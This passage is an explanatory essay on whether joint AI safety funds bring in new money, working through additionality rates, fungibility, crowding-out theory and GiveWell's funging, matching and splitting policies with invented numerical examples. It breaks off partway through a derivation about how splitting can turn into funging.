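# Do joint AI safety funds add new money? Additionality and fungibility among AI safety funders

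## What does it mean for money in a joint fund to be additional?

Additionality is the extent to which money goes to a purpose that would not have received it otherwise. For aid agencies that subsidise private firms, Heinrich-Fernandes (2014), in *New DCED publication*, frames the question as whether a business could and would carry out the project without the subsidy. The same question arises in AI safety, the research, policy work and training meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. A handful of funders provide most of the philanthropic money for this work, and they sometimes announce it together. A joint fund is any arrangement in which several funders announce money for a shared purpose, whether or not they pool it. The headline total is the sum they announce.

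Suppose three foundations announce a $30 million fund for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. They had planned to spend $12 million of it on such testing before anyone proposed the fund. They move another $6 million from their other AI safety grants, such as fellowships. The remaining $12 million is money that AI safety would not otherwise have had. The foundations can honestly announce $30 million, since that is what the fund will spend.

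The additionality rate expresses the difference as a share of the announcement:

additionality rate = (total given with the fund − total given without it) ÷ headline total

Suppose the three foundations would have given $50 million to AI safety without the fund. With it, they give $62 million, of which $30 million goes through the fund and $32 million goes to other AI safety work. The additionality rate is (62 − 50) ÷ 30, or 40%.

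The $50 million baseline is what the same funders would have given to the same purpose without the joint fund. Nobody can observe this amount, so the result depends on how one estimates it. If the foundations gave $40 million last year and an analyst uses that figure instead, the rate rises to 73%, because the analyst attributes to the fund growth that would have happened without it.

Governments have argued for years about what counts as additional in climate finance, where rich countries promised poorer ones "new and additional" money. *Baseline for trust* (Stadelmann, Roberts and Huq, 2010) found that contributor countries had no clear baseline for measuring the promised money, and proposed projections of business-as-usual aid as a short-term fix. *Keeping a Big Promise* compares eight candidate baselines. Without a baseline, a funding target can double even if nobody plans to give more.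 The Center for Global Development, a think tank, later criticised the $100 billion climate goal of 2009 for lacking one, and argued that even a new target of $200 billion a year would amount to no ambition at all.

### Pooled funds, aligned grants and fungible money

Members of a joint fund can contribute in two ways. In a pooled fund, they pay into one account, and grants are chosen through a shared process. In aligned grantmaking, each member makes grants from its own budget and counts them towards the joint total.

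Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations concerned with AI's effects on society at large, combines a pooled fund with aligned grants. According to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025), the five-year total of $500 million includes both the pooled fund, managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, and the grants members make across their own portfolios. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announces aligned grants, including $2 million each to the AI Now Institute and the Brookings Institution. MacArthur describes the coalition's money as "new investments", but the announcement doesn't state how much MacArthur would have given those organisations without the coalition, which is needed to calculate an additionality rate.

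The structure of a joint fund doesn't by itself show whether the money is additional. A foundation can pay its share of a pool by cutting its own programme, which adds no new money. A coalition can also persuade a member to make an aligned grant it would never have considered alone, and that grant is additional even though the money is not pooled.

 Payment into a pool shows where money went, and says little about where it came from.

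The difficulty arises because money is fungible, meaning that money given for one purpose frees other money for use elsewhere. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* illustrates this with an invented $10 million grant for childhood vaccination. If the government would have paid for the vaccines anyway, it now has $10 million to spend on something it ranked lower, and the grant's real effect is to fund that lower-ranked programme. Similarly, if a fourth donor adds $5 million to the invented testing fund and the three foundations respond by moving $5 million of their own back to fellowships, the fourth donor has in effect paid for fellowships.

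The chance that someone else would have paid is usually between zero and certainty. For one malaria programme, GiveWell puts the chance that another large malaria funder would fund it if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. On those figures alone, a dollar from GiveWell brings the programme an expected 80 cents of new money in Sokoto and 35 cents in Togo. This is one important reason GiveWell rates the programme at around 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and around 11 times in Togo. GiveWell's staff call these probabilities "necessarily subjective guesses", and an estimate of what an AI safety funder would have done is unlikely to be firmer.

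### The recipient, the field and all giving

In the invented case, 40% of the money is additional for AI safety as a field. The rate is higher for the groups that test AI models. They would have received $12 million and now receive $30 million, so their rate is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. The rates differ because the $6 million that came out of fellowships is new money for these groups but not for the field.

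The rate is probably lower for charitable giving as a whole. Suppose $9 million of the $12 million new to AI safety came from the foundations' global health programmes, and the other $3 million would otherwise have stayed in their endowments. Total giving then rises by only $3 million, a rate of 10%. Someone who thinks AI safety is the better use of the $9 million will still welcome the move, but the rate does not measure the relative value of the two causes.

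Seema Jayachandran's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (Center for Global Development, 2025) compares two nonprofits to show how much these levels can differ. One beats three qualified rivals to a $2 million government contract. The other persuades a rich donor to give $1 million that would have gone on a bigger yacht. The contract brings its winner more money, but a rival would have done similar work with the same $2 million. The donation adds $1 million to the cause. Jayachandran notes that the contract adds more good only if its winner is at least twice as effective as the next-best rival. If the winner does *w* of good per dollar and the rival *r*, the contract adds 2(*w* − *r*) and the donation adds *w*, which are equal when *w* = 2*r*.

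Data on total charitable giving reveals little about whether a particular fund adds new money. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Have Donor-Advised Funds and Other Philanthropic Innovations Changed the Flow of Giving* examines whether donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants over time, brought net new money into US philanthropy. Giving stayed between 1.6% and 1.8% of GDP from 1976 to 1996 and between 1.9% and 2.1% over the following two decades. This steadiness is some reason to suspect that new giving vehicles mostly redirect money, but a $30 million fund could consist entirely of new money and still be too small to noticeably change the national total.

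Timing complicates additionality at every level. If the foundations in the invented case would have given $4 million of the new money to AI safety next year anyway, the rate is 40% this year but only 27% over two years, and next year's applicants face a shortfall. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) found that donations to a charity rose when it ran a major fundraising appeal, with no later fall to offset the rise. Donations to other charities also rose at first but then dropped, which means donors had merely given sooner. Those were public appeals, so the result transfers only loosely to foundations with annual budgets. Giving sooner can also be valuable in itself. Coefficient Giving argues in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

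### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz too. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, runs a similar process for several funders at once. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Several smaller funds make regrants, which are grants from money they received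 as grants.

The figures below come from the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some money appears in more than one row.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 from public grant lists, which are incomplete; 2026 is a projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2026 is an estimate |
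| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2025 from a staff member's post; 2026 is a target from hiring materials since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 2026 is an upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 2026 is a plan from a job posting |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | 2025 from published totals; 2026 covers the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
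| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025 as announced; 2026 is an estimate |
| Small regranting funds (AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact, Transformative AI Fund) | about $22M | about $63M | Sums of four entries, largely estimates and extrapolations |

The OpenAI Foundation's row is the least certain. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes its 2025 grants as $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, so none of that money counts as AI safety funding. For 2026, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported more than $130 million of grants nearing completion. That programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and by 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of grantees.

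### Why one dominant funder matters

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 column and a little over half of the 2026 column. At that size, small changes in its spending can outweigh another funder's whole programme. For example, 1% of a $1 billion budget is $10 million, which is what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025. An outsider would struggle to notice a cut that small. In autumn 2026, Manifund recorded a drop of about $12 million in one of Coefficient's published 2025 totals, as much as all the new money in the invented fund, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified grants.

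Coefficient's baseline is also unusually hard to estimate. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said it was acting urgently because of faster AI progress and a possible wave of new donors. If Coefficient had joined a large joint fund that spring, an evaluator using the letter to set the baseline would have credited the fund with several hundred million dollars of growth that had other causes.

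The same donors also give through several channels. SFF's expected total nearly doubled in 2026, but Tallinn's part of the main round, $34.1 million, is about what SFF recommended in all of 2025. Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million. How much of that is new to AI safety depends on what he would otherwise have done with it, and an obvious alternative is giving it through Good Ventures. Recipients overlap too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters of one research organisation. When a joint fund supports such a group, its members are often paying for something that one of them already funds. Outside funders were also still scarce in mid-2026, when the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long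 time.

However, a dominant funder does not always displace other people's money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that money is less fungible in policy work, where a group's influence depends partly on who pays for it. Many grantees also want to get only a minority of their income from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Coefficient estimates that when a group has reached that limit, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give it about a dollar more. Coefficient was recruiting donors when it wrote this, and the second dollar is new to the field only if Good Ventures would not otherwise have spent it on another AI safety group. An outside dollar could therefore add nothing to a group's budget if Good Ventures cuts its own grant to match, or about two dollars if the group needed other donors before it would take more from Good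 Ventures.

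## Why might a grant fail to raise the total a cause receives?

A large funder has a reason to cut its grant when someone else gives to the same project, because the project still goes ahead and the funder can spend the difference elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the problem this causes in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). In his example, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, meaning the further money it could use well. If Alice hears that Bob will fill it, she does best to give nothing and fund her next choice instead, and the same is true for Bob if he hears about Alice's plans. So both gain by keeping quiet and waiting, and neither has much reason to be honest about how much they like the charity.

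A donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million, while the donor, who was keener on SCI, put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the promised gift towards its own target, it would steer $1 million less to SCI from elsewhere, so SCI would end up with about $6.3 million and the gift would add nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had said nothing and given last, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, halfway between these totals, so the gift raised SCI's expected total by about $500,000.

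A grant can leave a project's total funding unchanged even when no funder waits or hides anything. Suppose funder A plans to give $1 million to a project that tests AI models for deception, which is as much as the project can use well. Funder B then gives the project $300,000. A cuts its grant to $700,000 and gives the other $300,000 to its second choice, a course for new researchers. The project still receives $1 million, and the course receives $300,000 it would not otherwise have had. B has in effect paid for the course, although its records list a grant for testing.

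The course is AI safety work, so the field's total still rises by $300,000. If A's second choice had been malaria nets, the total would not have risen.

A might also cut its grant by less than B gives. Say A offsets a share *f* of B's gift, and B thinks a dollar does *p* of good at the project and *s* at A's second choice. A dollar from B then does this much good:

(1 − *f*)*p* + *fs*

If *p* is 10 and *s* is 8, B loses a fifth of the value of its gift under full offsetting. If B thinks the course is useless, so that *s* is 0, it loses all of that value. Michelle Hutchinson made a related point in a comment on GiveWell's post. She wrote that if Alice and Bob trusted each other's judgement, they wouldn't mind which of them paid for the charity, and they could look for the best second choice together. The dilemma therefore becomes more severe as funders' views diverge.

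### Why donors can undo each other's gifts

Economists have a standard model of this behaviour. A donor has wealth *w* and divides it between a gift *g* to some shared purpose and *x*, its spending on everything else. For a foundation, *x* would include grants to other causes. The donor cares about *x* and about *G*, the total that the purpose receives from everyone, so it chooses its gift to maximise

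*u*(*x*, *G*), subject to *x* + *g* = *w*.

Call the other donors' gifts *R*, so that *G* = *g* + *R*. Adding *R* to both sides of the budget gives

*x* + *G* = *w* + *R*.

The donor is in effect dividing its own wealth, *w*, plus other people's gifts, *R*, between the shared purpose and everything else. It can't push the total for the shared purpose below *R*, since it can't take back other people's gifts, but as long as it wants to give something, the total it chooses depends only on *w* + *R*. If the donor becomes $1 million poorer and the others give $1 million more, that sum is unchanged, so the donor wants the same total as before and reaches it by giving $1 million less.

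Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, showed that when every donor behaves this way, moving wealth from one donor to another leaves the total unchanged, even if the two have quite different tastes. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised the result and showed that under weak assumptions only one set of gifts is an equilibrium, meaning that no donor would want to change their gift given what the others give.

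The proof is short, and the version here follows Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. Assume that a donor with more to divide always wants a larger total. Then for each donor who gives, one value of *w* + *R* corresponds to each total it might want. Call that value *h*(*G*), where *h* can differ between donors. Now add up *w* + *R* = *h*(*G*) over all *n* donors who give. Each donor's gift appears in the *R* of the other *n* − 1, so the sum is

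*W* + (*n* − 1)*G* = sum of the *h*(*G*),

where *W* is the donors' combined wealth. Individual wealth has dropped out of the equation. As long as *W* stays the same, so does *G*, and so does each donor's spending on everything else, which is *h*(*G*) − *G*. A donor who gains $1 million therefore gives exactly $1 million more, and a donor who loses $1 million gives exactly $1 million less.

An invented example with two donors illustrates this, along with some things a joint fund might do. Each donor starts with $12 million and tries to maximize *x* × *G*, so it always wants a total of (*w* + *R*)/2.

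| Situation | The two donors' direct gifts | Other money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor acts alone | $4M and $4M | none | $8M |
| The first donor's wealth falls by $3M and the second's rises by $3M | $1M and $7M | none | $8M |
| Each donor pays $2M into a pooled fund, then decides on its direct gifts | $2M and $2M | $4M from the fund | $8M |
| An outsider gives $3M | $3M and $3M | $3M from the outsider | $9M |
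| The donors bind themselves to the equal gifts that suit them both best | $6M and $6M | none | $12M |

Donors to the pooled fund can truthfully announce $4 million, and all of it reaches the cause. But each donor has cut its direct gifts by exactly what it paid into the fund, so the additionality rate is zero.

The outsider's $3 million gift raises the total by $1 million, because neither of the original pair had to become poorer to provide it. The increase is smaller than the gift because the pair act as though they were $3 million richer and spend part of that on other things. If there were only one donor, an outside dollar would raise the total by however much the donor would give the cause from an extra dollar of its own. This matters for a funder like Coefficient Giving, which supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, according to Manifund. If such a funder would put 40 cents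 of any extra dollar into AI safety, an outside dollar adds 40 cents to the field. The increase shrinks when there are more donors. With nine donors like the ones in the table, the outsider's $3 million would raise the total by only $300,000.

A binding agreement raises the total by $4 million and leaves both donors better off. Warr notes that donors who give separately typically produce less of a shared good than they would choose together, and a joint fund could in principle close this gap. But the agreement has to bind, because if one donor keeps giving $6 million, the other would serve its own preferences best by cutting its gift to $3 million. A fund whose members remain free to adjust their other grants looks much more like the pooled fund in the table.

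### How far the result applies to real funders

The theorem holds only under strong assumptions. Donors must know what others give, take those gifts as fixed, and care about the total but not who supplied it. Everyone affected must also already be giving, and giving at least as much as they stand to lose. If the first donor in the table loses $5 million to the second, it would have to make a negative gift to keep the total at $8 million. Instead, it gives nothing, the second donor gives $8.5 million, and the total rises. So moving money from a foundation that doesn't fund AI safety to one that does should usually raise the field's total.

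Warr's argument also covers only one shared purpose, and AI safety funders support many. When donors give to several purposes, adding up their budgets leaves more equations than unknowns, so the proof doesn't apply directly. Later theorists found that the result often still holds. Faias and colleagues describe work by Cornes and Itaya (2010), who showed that neutrality holds when some donors link the purposes by giving to more than one. Suppose one donor funds only technical research, another funds only policy, and a large donor funds both. If $1 million moves from the technical donor to the policy donor, the technical donor cuts its grants by $1 million. The large donor then shifts $1 million from policy to technical research, and the policy donor gives $1 million more to policy, so neither total changes. A dominant funder that supports most parts of the field is well placed to link purposes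 in this way.

There is some reason to distrust the model, though. It implies that donors with the same tastes all end up with the same amount left for everything else, however rich they were to begin with. In the table, both donors have $8 million left even after $3 million has moved between them. A foundation with $10 billion and one with $100 million plainly don't end up with the same amount left. Faias and colleagues quote the economists Boadway and Keen, who called such results "apparently implausible".

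James Andreoni revised the model so that donors care about their own gift as well as the total. The donor maximises *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*), where the last term stands for the "warm glow" of having given. *Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni 1989) developed this model, and *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni 1990) applied it to charity. Someone else's dollar brings the donor no glow, so it is not a perfect replacement for the donor's own. A donor who learns of another gift still cuts back, but by less than the amount of that gift, so crowding out is incomplete.

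If the two invented donors maximise *x* × *G* × *g* instead, each gives $7.2 million and the cause receives $14.4 million. If each then pays $2 million into the pooled fund and gets no warm glow from that payment, their direct gifts fall to about $5.8 million each and the total rises to about $15.6 million. The fund's additionality rate is about 29%, compared with zero when the model leaves out warm glow.

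However, the improvement depends on the members not feeling that the pool's grants are their own. If paying into the pool gives them as much warm glow as a direct grant, they cut their direct gifts to $5.2 million and the total goes back to $14.4 million. Warm glow discourages donors from cutting their grants when strangers or governments give, but it does much less to stop them from moving their own money. Coalitions usually give their members public credit for joining, which brings them closer to the case where warm glow doesn't help.

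It isn't clear what warm glow means for a foundation with professional staff, but it could be public credit, loyalty to grantees, or a programme officer's wish to have built something. A fixed budget can have a similar effect. If a foundation's board has set aside $50 million for AI safety this year, an outside gift can change which projects the foundation supports but can't lower its total for the field. This holds only until the board sets the next budget, when it may notice that others are giving more.

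### Can a small gift have no effect at all?

People who choose charities by their results can overlook all of this. Budolfson and Spears, in a chapter published in 2019, write the good done by a donated dollar as a product of three terms:

(change in good ÷ change in the charity's activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in its budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in the donor's gift)

A charity can rank at the top on the first two terms while the last one is zero. Because the terms are multiplied, the product is then zero however good the project is. This happened with funder B, whose $300,000 did not change the testing project's budget. Budolfson and Spears call this a "hidden zero" and warn that a gift could even do harm, for instance if news of a small gift led a large donor to withdraw altogether.

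An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives conditions under which we would expect a donation to add nothing to the total a cause receives. The conditions are that the best charities can spend only so much money effectively, that large donors follow much the same advice as small ones, and that large donors have far more money than these charities need. If small donors gave less, large donors would probably fill the gap, so small donations would mostly save large donors money.

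Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* that a donation can do good even if it adds nothing to the charity's total, because a large funder can grant the money it saves to something else. If the funder works down a list of projects from best to worst, a small gift to any project near the top lets it support the first project it would otherwise have turned down. That project is usually worse than the one the small donor picked, but it could still be very good.

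Coefficient Giving's $1 billion grant to GiveWell in 2026 fits this account. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, Coefficient conceded that further money directed by GiveWell would now do less good per dollar than in the past couple of years, and that donors who redirected their gifts would be, to some degree, "perfectly rational". The grant therefore made other people's gifts less valuable, but not worthless.

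Todd's reply assumes that the large funder spends what it saves, as a funder with a fixed annual budget would. But a funder that pays for everything above some standard of quality and then stops may leave the money in its endowment, in which case the small donor's gift does good only if the funder spends that money later. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to quantify this. (To funge is to cut one's own grant because another funder has given to the same recipient.) The post assumes that the funder spends a constant fraction of its starting capital each year and that money has no charitable use after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work. If the funder spends 5% of its starting capital a year and AGI arrives in ten years, the funder will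 have spent half of that capital by then, so each dollar a small donor saves it is worth 50 cents.

The post applied this to Open Philanthropy's global health programme. If AGI had a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, a small gift to a charity whose funding gap Open Philanthropy would have filled anyway was worth about 55% of its face value. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the gift was worth about 35%.

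These figures are probably too pessimistic for AI safety. They rely on a guess about how fast one funder would spend on a different cause, and they assume its spending never speeds up. A commenter pointed out that AGI might take years to transform the economy, and allowing for useful grants during those years raised the results by around five percentage points. Coefficient has since accelerated its AI spending, and a funder has good reason to do so if it expects to run out of time for giving. Still, saving money for a patient funder seems to be worth less than saving money for one that would spend it this year.

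A different reply is that large donors rarely top up charities to an exact figure. In 2014 Good Ventures, which was giving more to GiveWell's top charities than all individual donors combined, could have waited until the end of December and then brought every charity to its target. Individuals' choices between those charities would then have had almost no effect on how much each one received. To avoid this, GiveWell and Good Ventures set the grants before the giving season began. GiveWell could then tell donors that their gifts would raise a charity's total by the full amount, unless the charity easily reached the most it could use. It admitted that one year's gifts might influence the next year's grants, but called the link "very indirect and rough", partly because Good Ventures generally gave in round numbers.

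That is a good answer to the claim that the last term is always exactly zero. It's weaker evidence about AI safety, where a funder often reviews a single organisation's budget in detail and can see who else has paid. Rounding doesn't reduce displacement much on average either. If a funder adjusts its grants only in steps of $100,000, most gifts of $1,000 won't affect its grants, but about one in a hundred will cause it to cut $100,000. A small donor who can't tell which gift that will be should expect to displace about $1,000.

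Lumpiness also affects what a charity can do with its money. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise evaluators for assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one. They describe two farmers moving a rock that neither could move alone. The first to arrive accomplishes nothing, so the second appears to do everything. They propose using the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over every possible order of arrival and so gives each farmer half the credit.

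The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob half the credit each when either of them would have filled the gap alone. That may be a fair way to share credit, but Alice's gift still adds nothing to the charity's budget if Bob would certainly have paid. Côté and Steuwer concede that the Shapley value requires more information than anyone usually has about aid programmes, and the same is presumably true of AI policy campaigns.

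### When one funder's money can't replace another's

A grant can fail to raise the total by replacing a rich funder's money, but only if that funder is willing and able to pay for the same thing. In AI safety, this condition often isn't met. The simplest reason is that Good Ventures won't fund some work. In 2024 it announced that it was leaving a handful of sub-causes, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It added that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy.

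An outside gift to a group that Good Ventures won't fund can't displace a Good Ventures grant, because there is no grant to cut. The gift could still displace money from other funders willing to support the group, who may be more alert to each other's plans because they know the largest funder won't step in. What Good Ventures will fund can also change. By the autumn of 2025 it had become open to considering a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and a donor who assumed otherwise could have paid for something that Good Ventures would now fund.

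In policy work, it also matters who the funder is. Coefficient says that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Suppose a Brussels think tank receives €500,000 from an American foundation, and a European donor then replaces half of it. The think tank's budget stays the same, but policymakers may be more willing to listen to it. The standard model leaves out this benefit because it combines all gifts into a single total.

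A pooled fund mixes its members' money, so a grantee that needs a recognisably European backer gains little from a European donor whose contribution arrives through an account shared with Americans. Coefficient says that in AI safety it typically advises other donors on their independent giving instead of creating centralised pooled funds. Aligned grantmaking keeps the donor's name on the grant, so it seems better where the source of money matters. However, aligned grants are also the easiest for a member to make by relabelling spending it had already budgeted.

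Many grantees also limit the share of their funding that can come from any one donor. Good Ventures therefore can't fill the whole gap, however much it likes the work, which leaves room for outside money.

A large funder may also miss projects it would like to support. Coefficient acknowledges that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. It says it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already supporting such work. Small grants are especially easy for a large funder to miss. Checking a $20,000 project can take almost as much staff time as checking a $500,000 one, so busy grantmakers tend to skip the smaller project. A small donor who already knows the researcher can check it more quickly.

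How much the small donor adds depends partly on timing. If the large funder would have found the project a year later, the gift buys one more year of work and then saves the large funder money. That year may matter most for a new organisation, which might not have survived it without the gift.

A shortage of staff has the opposite effect on projects the large funder already supports. If an outside donor pays for one of them, the funder has money left over but nobody free to find another use for it, so the money may stay in the endowment for some time. An outside donor who sees that a funder is short of grantmakers should therefore look for projects it has missed, and be more wary of giving to those on its public grants list.

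In the same October 2025 article, Coefficient estimates the combined advantage, saying it can typically recommend to outside donors AI safety grants that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. "Marginal" means the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still makes, so the estimate doesn't imply that outside donors beat Good Ventures' average grant. The article doesn't include a calculation, and Coefficient had an interest in the answer because it was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and inviting others who could give at least $250,000 a year. That is a reason to discount the estimate somewhat, though the people who made it also know Good Ventures' rejected and marginal grants better than almost anyone else.

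Three of Coefficient's reasons explain why an outside dollar might go further than a Good Ventures dollar: limits on what Good Ventures will fund, the value of different backers, and Coefficient's own blind spots. Its remaining reason is that the whole field is underfunded. Coefficient estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. If this shows AI safety money is valuable, the same is true of Good Ventures' money, so it doesn't support a ratio above one between outside and Good Ventures dollars.

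The advantage also depends on how much Good Ventures would have paid. A grant might be three times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. If Good Ventures would never have funded it, an outside dollar is worth three of Good Ventures' marginal dollars. If Good Ventures would have covered half of it, and puts what it saves into marginal grants, the outside dollar is worth (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1), or two. If Good Ventures would have covered all of it, the outside dollar is worth one, the same as a dollar given to Good Ventures.

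The ratio has probably changed since. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, over twice as much as in 2024. If more outside donors fund the opportunities that Good Ventures leaves, the best of them will be taken and the ratio will fall. But Coefficient's AI safety spending is growing very fast, and if that forces Good Ventures to accept weaker marginal grants, the ratio could rise even though outside donors' options haven't improved.

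## What rules can a dominant funder follow when others also give?

A funder much larger than the other donors can decide in advance how it will respond to their gifts, and that choice largely determines what those gifts add. The fullest public reasoning about this choice comes from GiveWell and Good Ventures between 2014 and 2016, when Good Ventures was supporting global health charities that GiveWell also recommended to the public. Tuna and Moskovitz, whose money Good Ventures gives away, later became the dominant donors in AI safety too. But GiveWell couldn't negotiate with the many people who made small gifts each December, whereas the main AI safety funders are few enough to talk to each other.

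GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares funging, matching and splitting. Under funging, Good Ventures would wait until February, see what individuals had given, and fill the remaining gaps. Every charity would reach its target, and Good Ventures would spend no more than it had to that year. But a donor's gift would only reduce Good Ventures' grant. GiveWell expected most donors not to notice this, and didn't want to give advice that appealed only to people who misunderstood it.

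Matching means giving in proportion to what others give. If Good Ventures matched individuals' donations dollar for dollar, individuals would have more reason to give, but they would also decide how Good Ventures spent its money. A strong charity that few people had heard of would get little, and a popular one might get more than it could use.

Splitting means paying a fixed share of a funding gap whatever other funders do. Good Ventures would commit to what it considered a fair share, so each dollar from an individual would add a dollar to the total. The drawback is that the rest of the gap stays open if individuals don't fill it.

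The table applies these policies to an invented charity with a $10 million gap. Under matching, the large donor matches dollar for dollar, and under splitting, its share is 50%.

| Policy | Total if others give $2M | Total if others give $4M | What an extra outside dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $10M | $10M | Nothing |
| Matching | $4M | $8M | $2 |
| Splitting | $7M | $9M | $1 |

The table treats other people's gifts as fixed, but the main argument against funging is that it would change them. Individuals who understood the policy might give nothing, leaving the large donor to pay the full $10 million. The harm depends on what they do with the money instead. GiveWell expected individuals to give tens of millions of dollars to its top charities in 2015 and thought the amount could grow a lot, so it worried about driving away future donors as well as current ones.

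According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, thought funging might not cause that damage for a couple of years. In laboratory games, people tend to respond slowly when their incentives change, then converge on roughly what theory predicts. So a funder that funges shouldn't be very reassured if other people's giving doesn't drop immediately.

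### What Good Ventures did in 2014 and 2015

In the 2014 SCI case, GiveWell could negotiate the $6.8 million target, halfway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million, because it was dealing with a single large donor. GiveWell thought ignoring the donor's plans would have been unfair to its other readers. But using the information to cancel out the whole gift would have been antagonistic and given donors a reason to keep their plans secret.

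David Barry, a reader, suggested weighting the two totals by the money behind them. GiveWell was trying to move $3.3 million to SCI and the donor $1 million, so the target would be about $6.53 million and the gift would add about $230,000 rather than $500,000. Barry also showed that donors could gain by exaggerating if the two sides averaged their preferred targets instead. A donor who said SCI should have $25 million would raise the weighted average by $4.35 million with a gift of only $1 million. GiveWell's settlement didn't reward such exaggeration, because its upper figure was limited by what the donor could give.

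For everyone else, GiveWell avoided publishing frequent updates on how much each charity had raised. It planned to announce only when a charity was sure to raise as much as it could use. More detailed updates would have helped donors cancel out each other's gifts.

In 2015 GiveWell adopted a form of splitting. It recommended that Good Ventures give the greater of two amounts:

- 100% of the "must-fund" gaps, which GiveWell considered the most valuable. These came to $24.9 million.
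- 50% of all the gaps that were well suited to individual donors and where money would do significantly more good than cash transfers to very poor people. This came to about $44.4 million.

The recommendation was therefore about $44.4 million. GiveWell was willing to leave good opportunities unfunded to preserve other donors' incentive to give, but not the must-fund ones. It chose 50% largely because it didn't want to base the figure, or appear to base it, on how much it expected individuals to give. If Good Ventures' share had depended on that forecast, larger gifts from individuals could have led it to give less, which is a form of funging.

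The 50% applied to the total. GiveWell filled gaps in order of priority until the money ran out, so Good Ventures fully funded the highest-priority gaps and left much of the rest to individuals. Paying half of each gap below the must-fund line would have produced fairly similar grants that year.

### How splitting can become funging

Splitting protects other donors only if the large donor doesn't later shrink its share because of their gifts. Carl Shulman, who was then doing some consulting for GiveWell on Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the large donor's share can shrink in this way when unfilled gaps carry over from year to year.

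Suppose a large donor fills half of a charity's gap each January, and you give $1 in December. The gap left at the end of the year is $1 smaller. If a fraction *c* of any unfilled gap carries over, next January's gap is smaller by *c* dollars, and the large donor gives 0.5*c* less. The gap left after that grant is also smaller by 0.5*c*. Some of this difference carries over again, so the following January the large donor gives (0.5*c*)² less, and so on. Adding up all the cuts gives

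0.5*c* + (0.5*c*)² + (0.5*c*)³ + … = 0.5*c* ÷ (1 − 0.5*c*)

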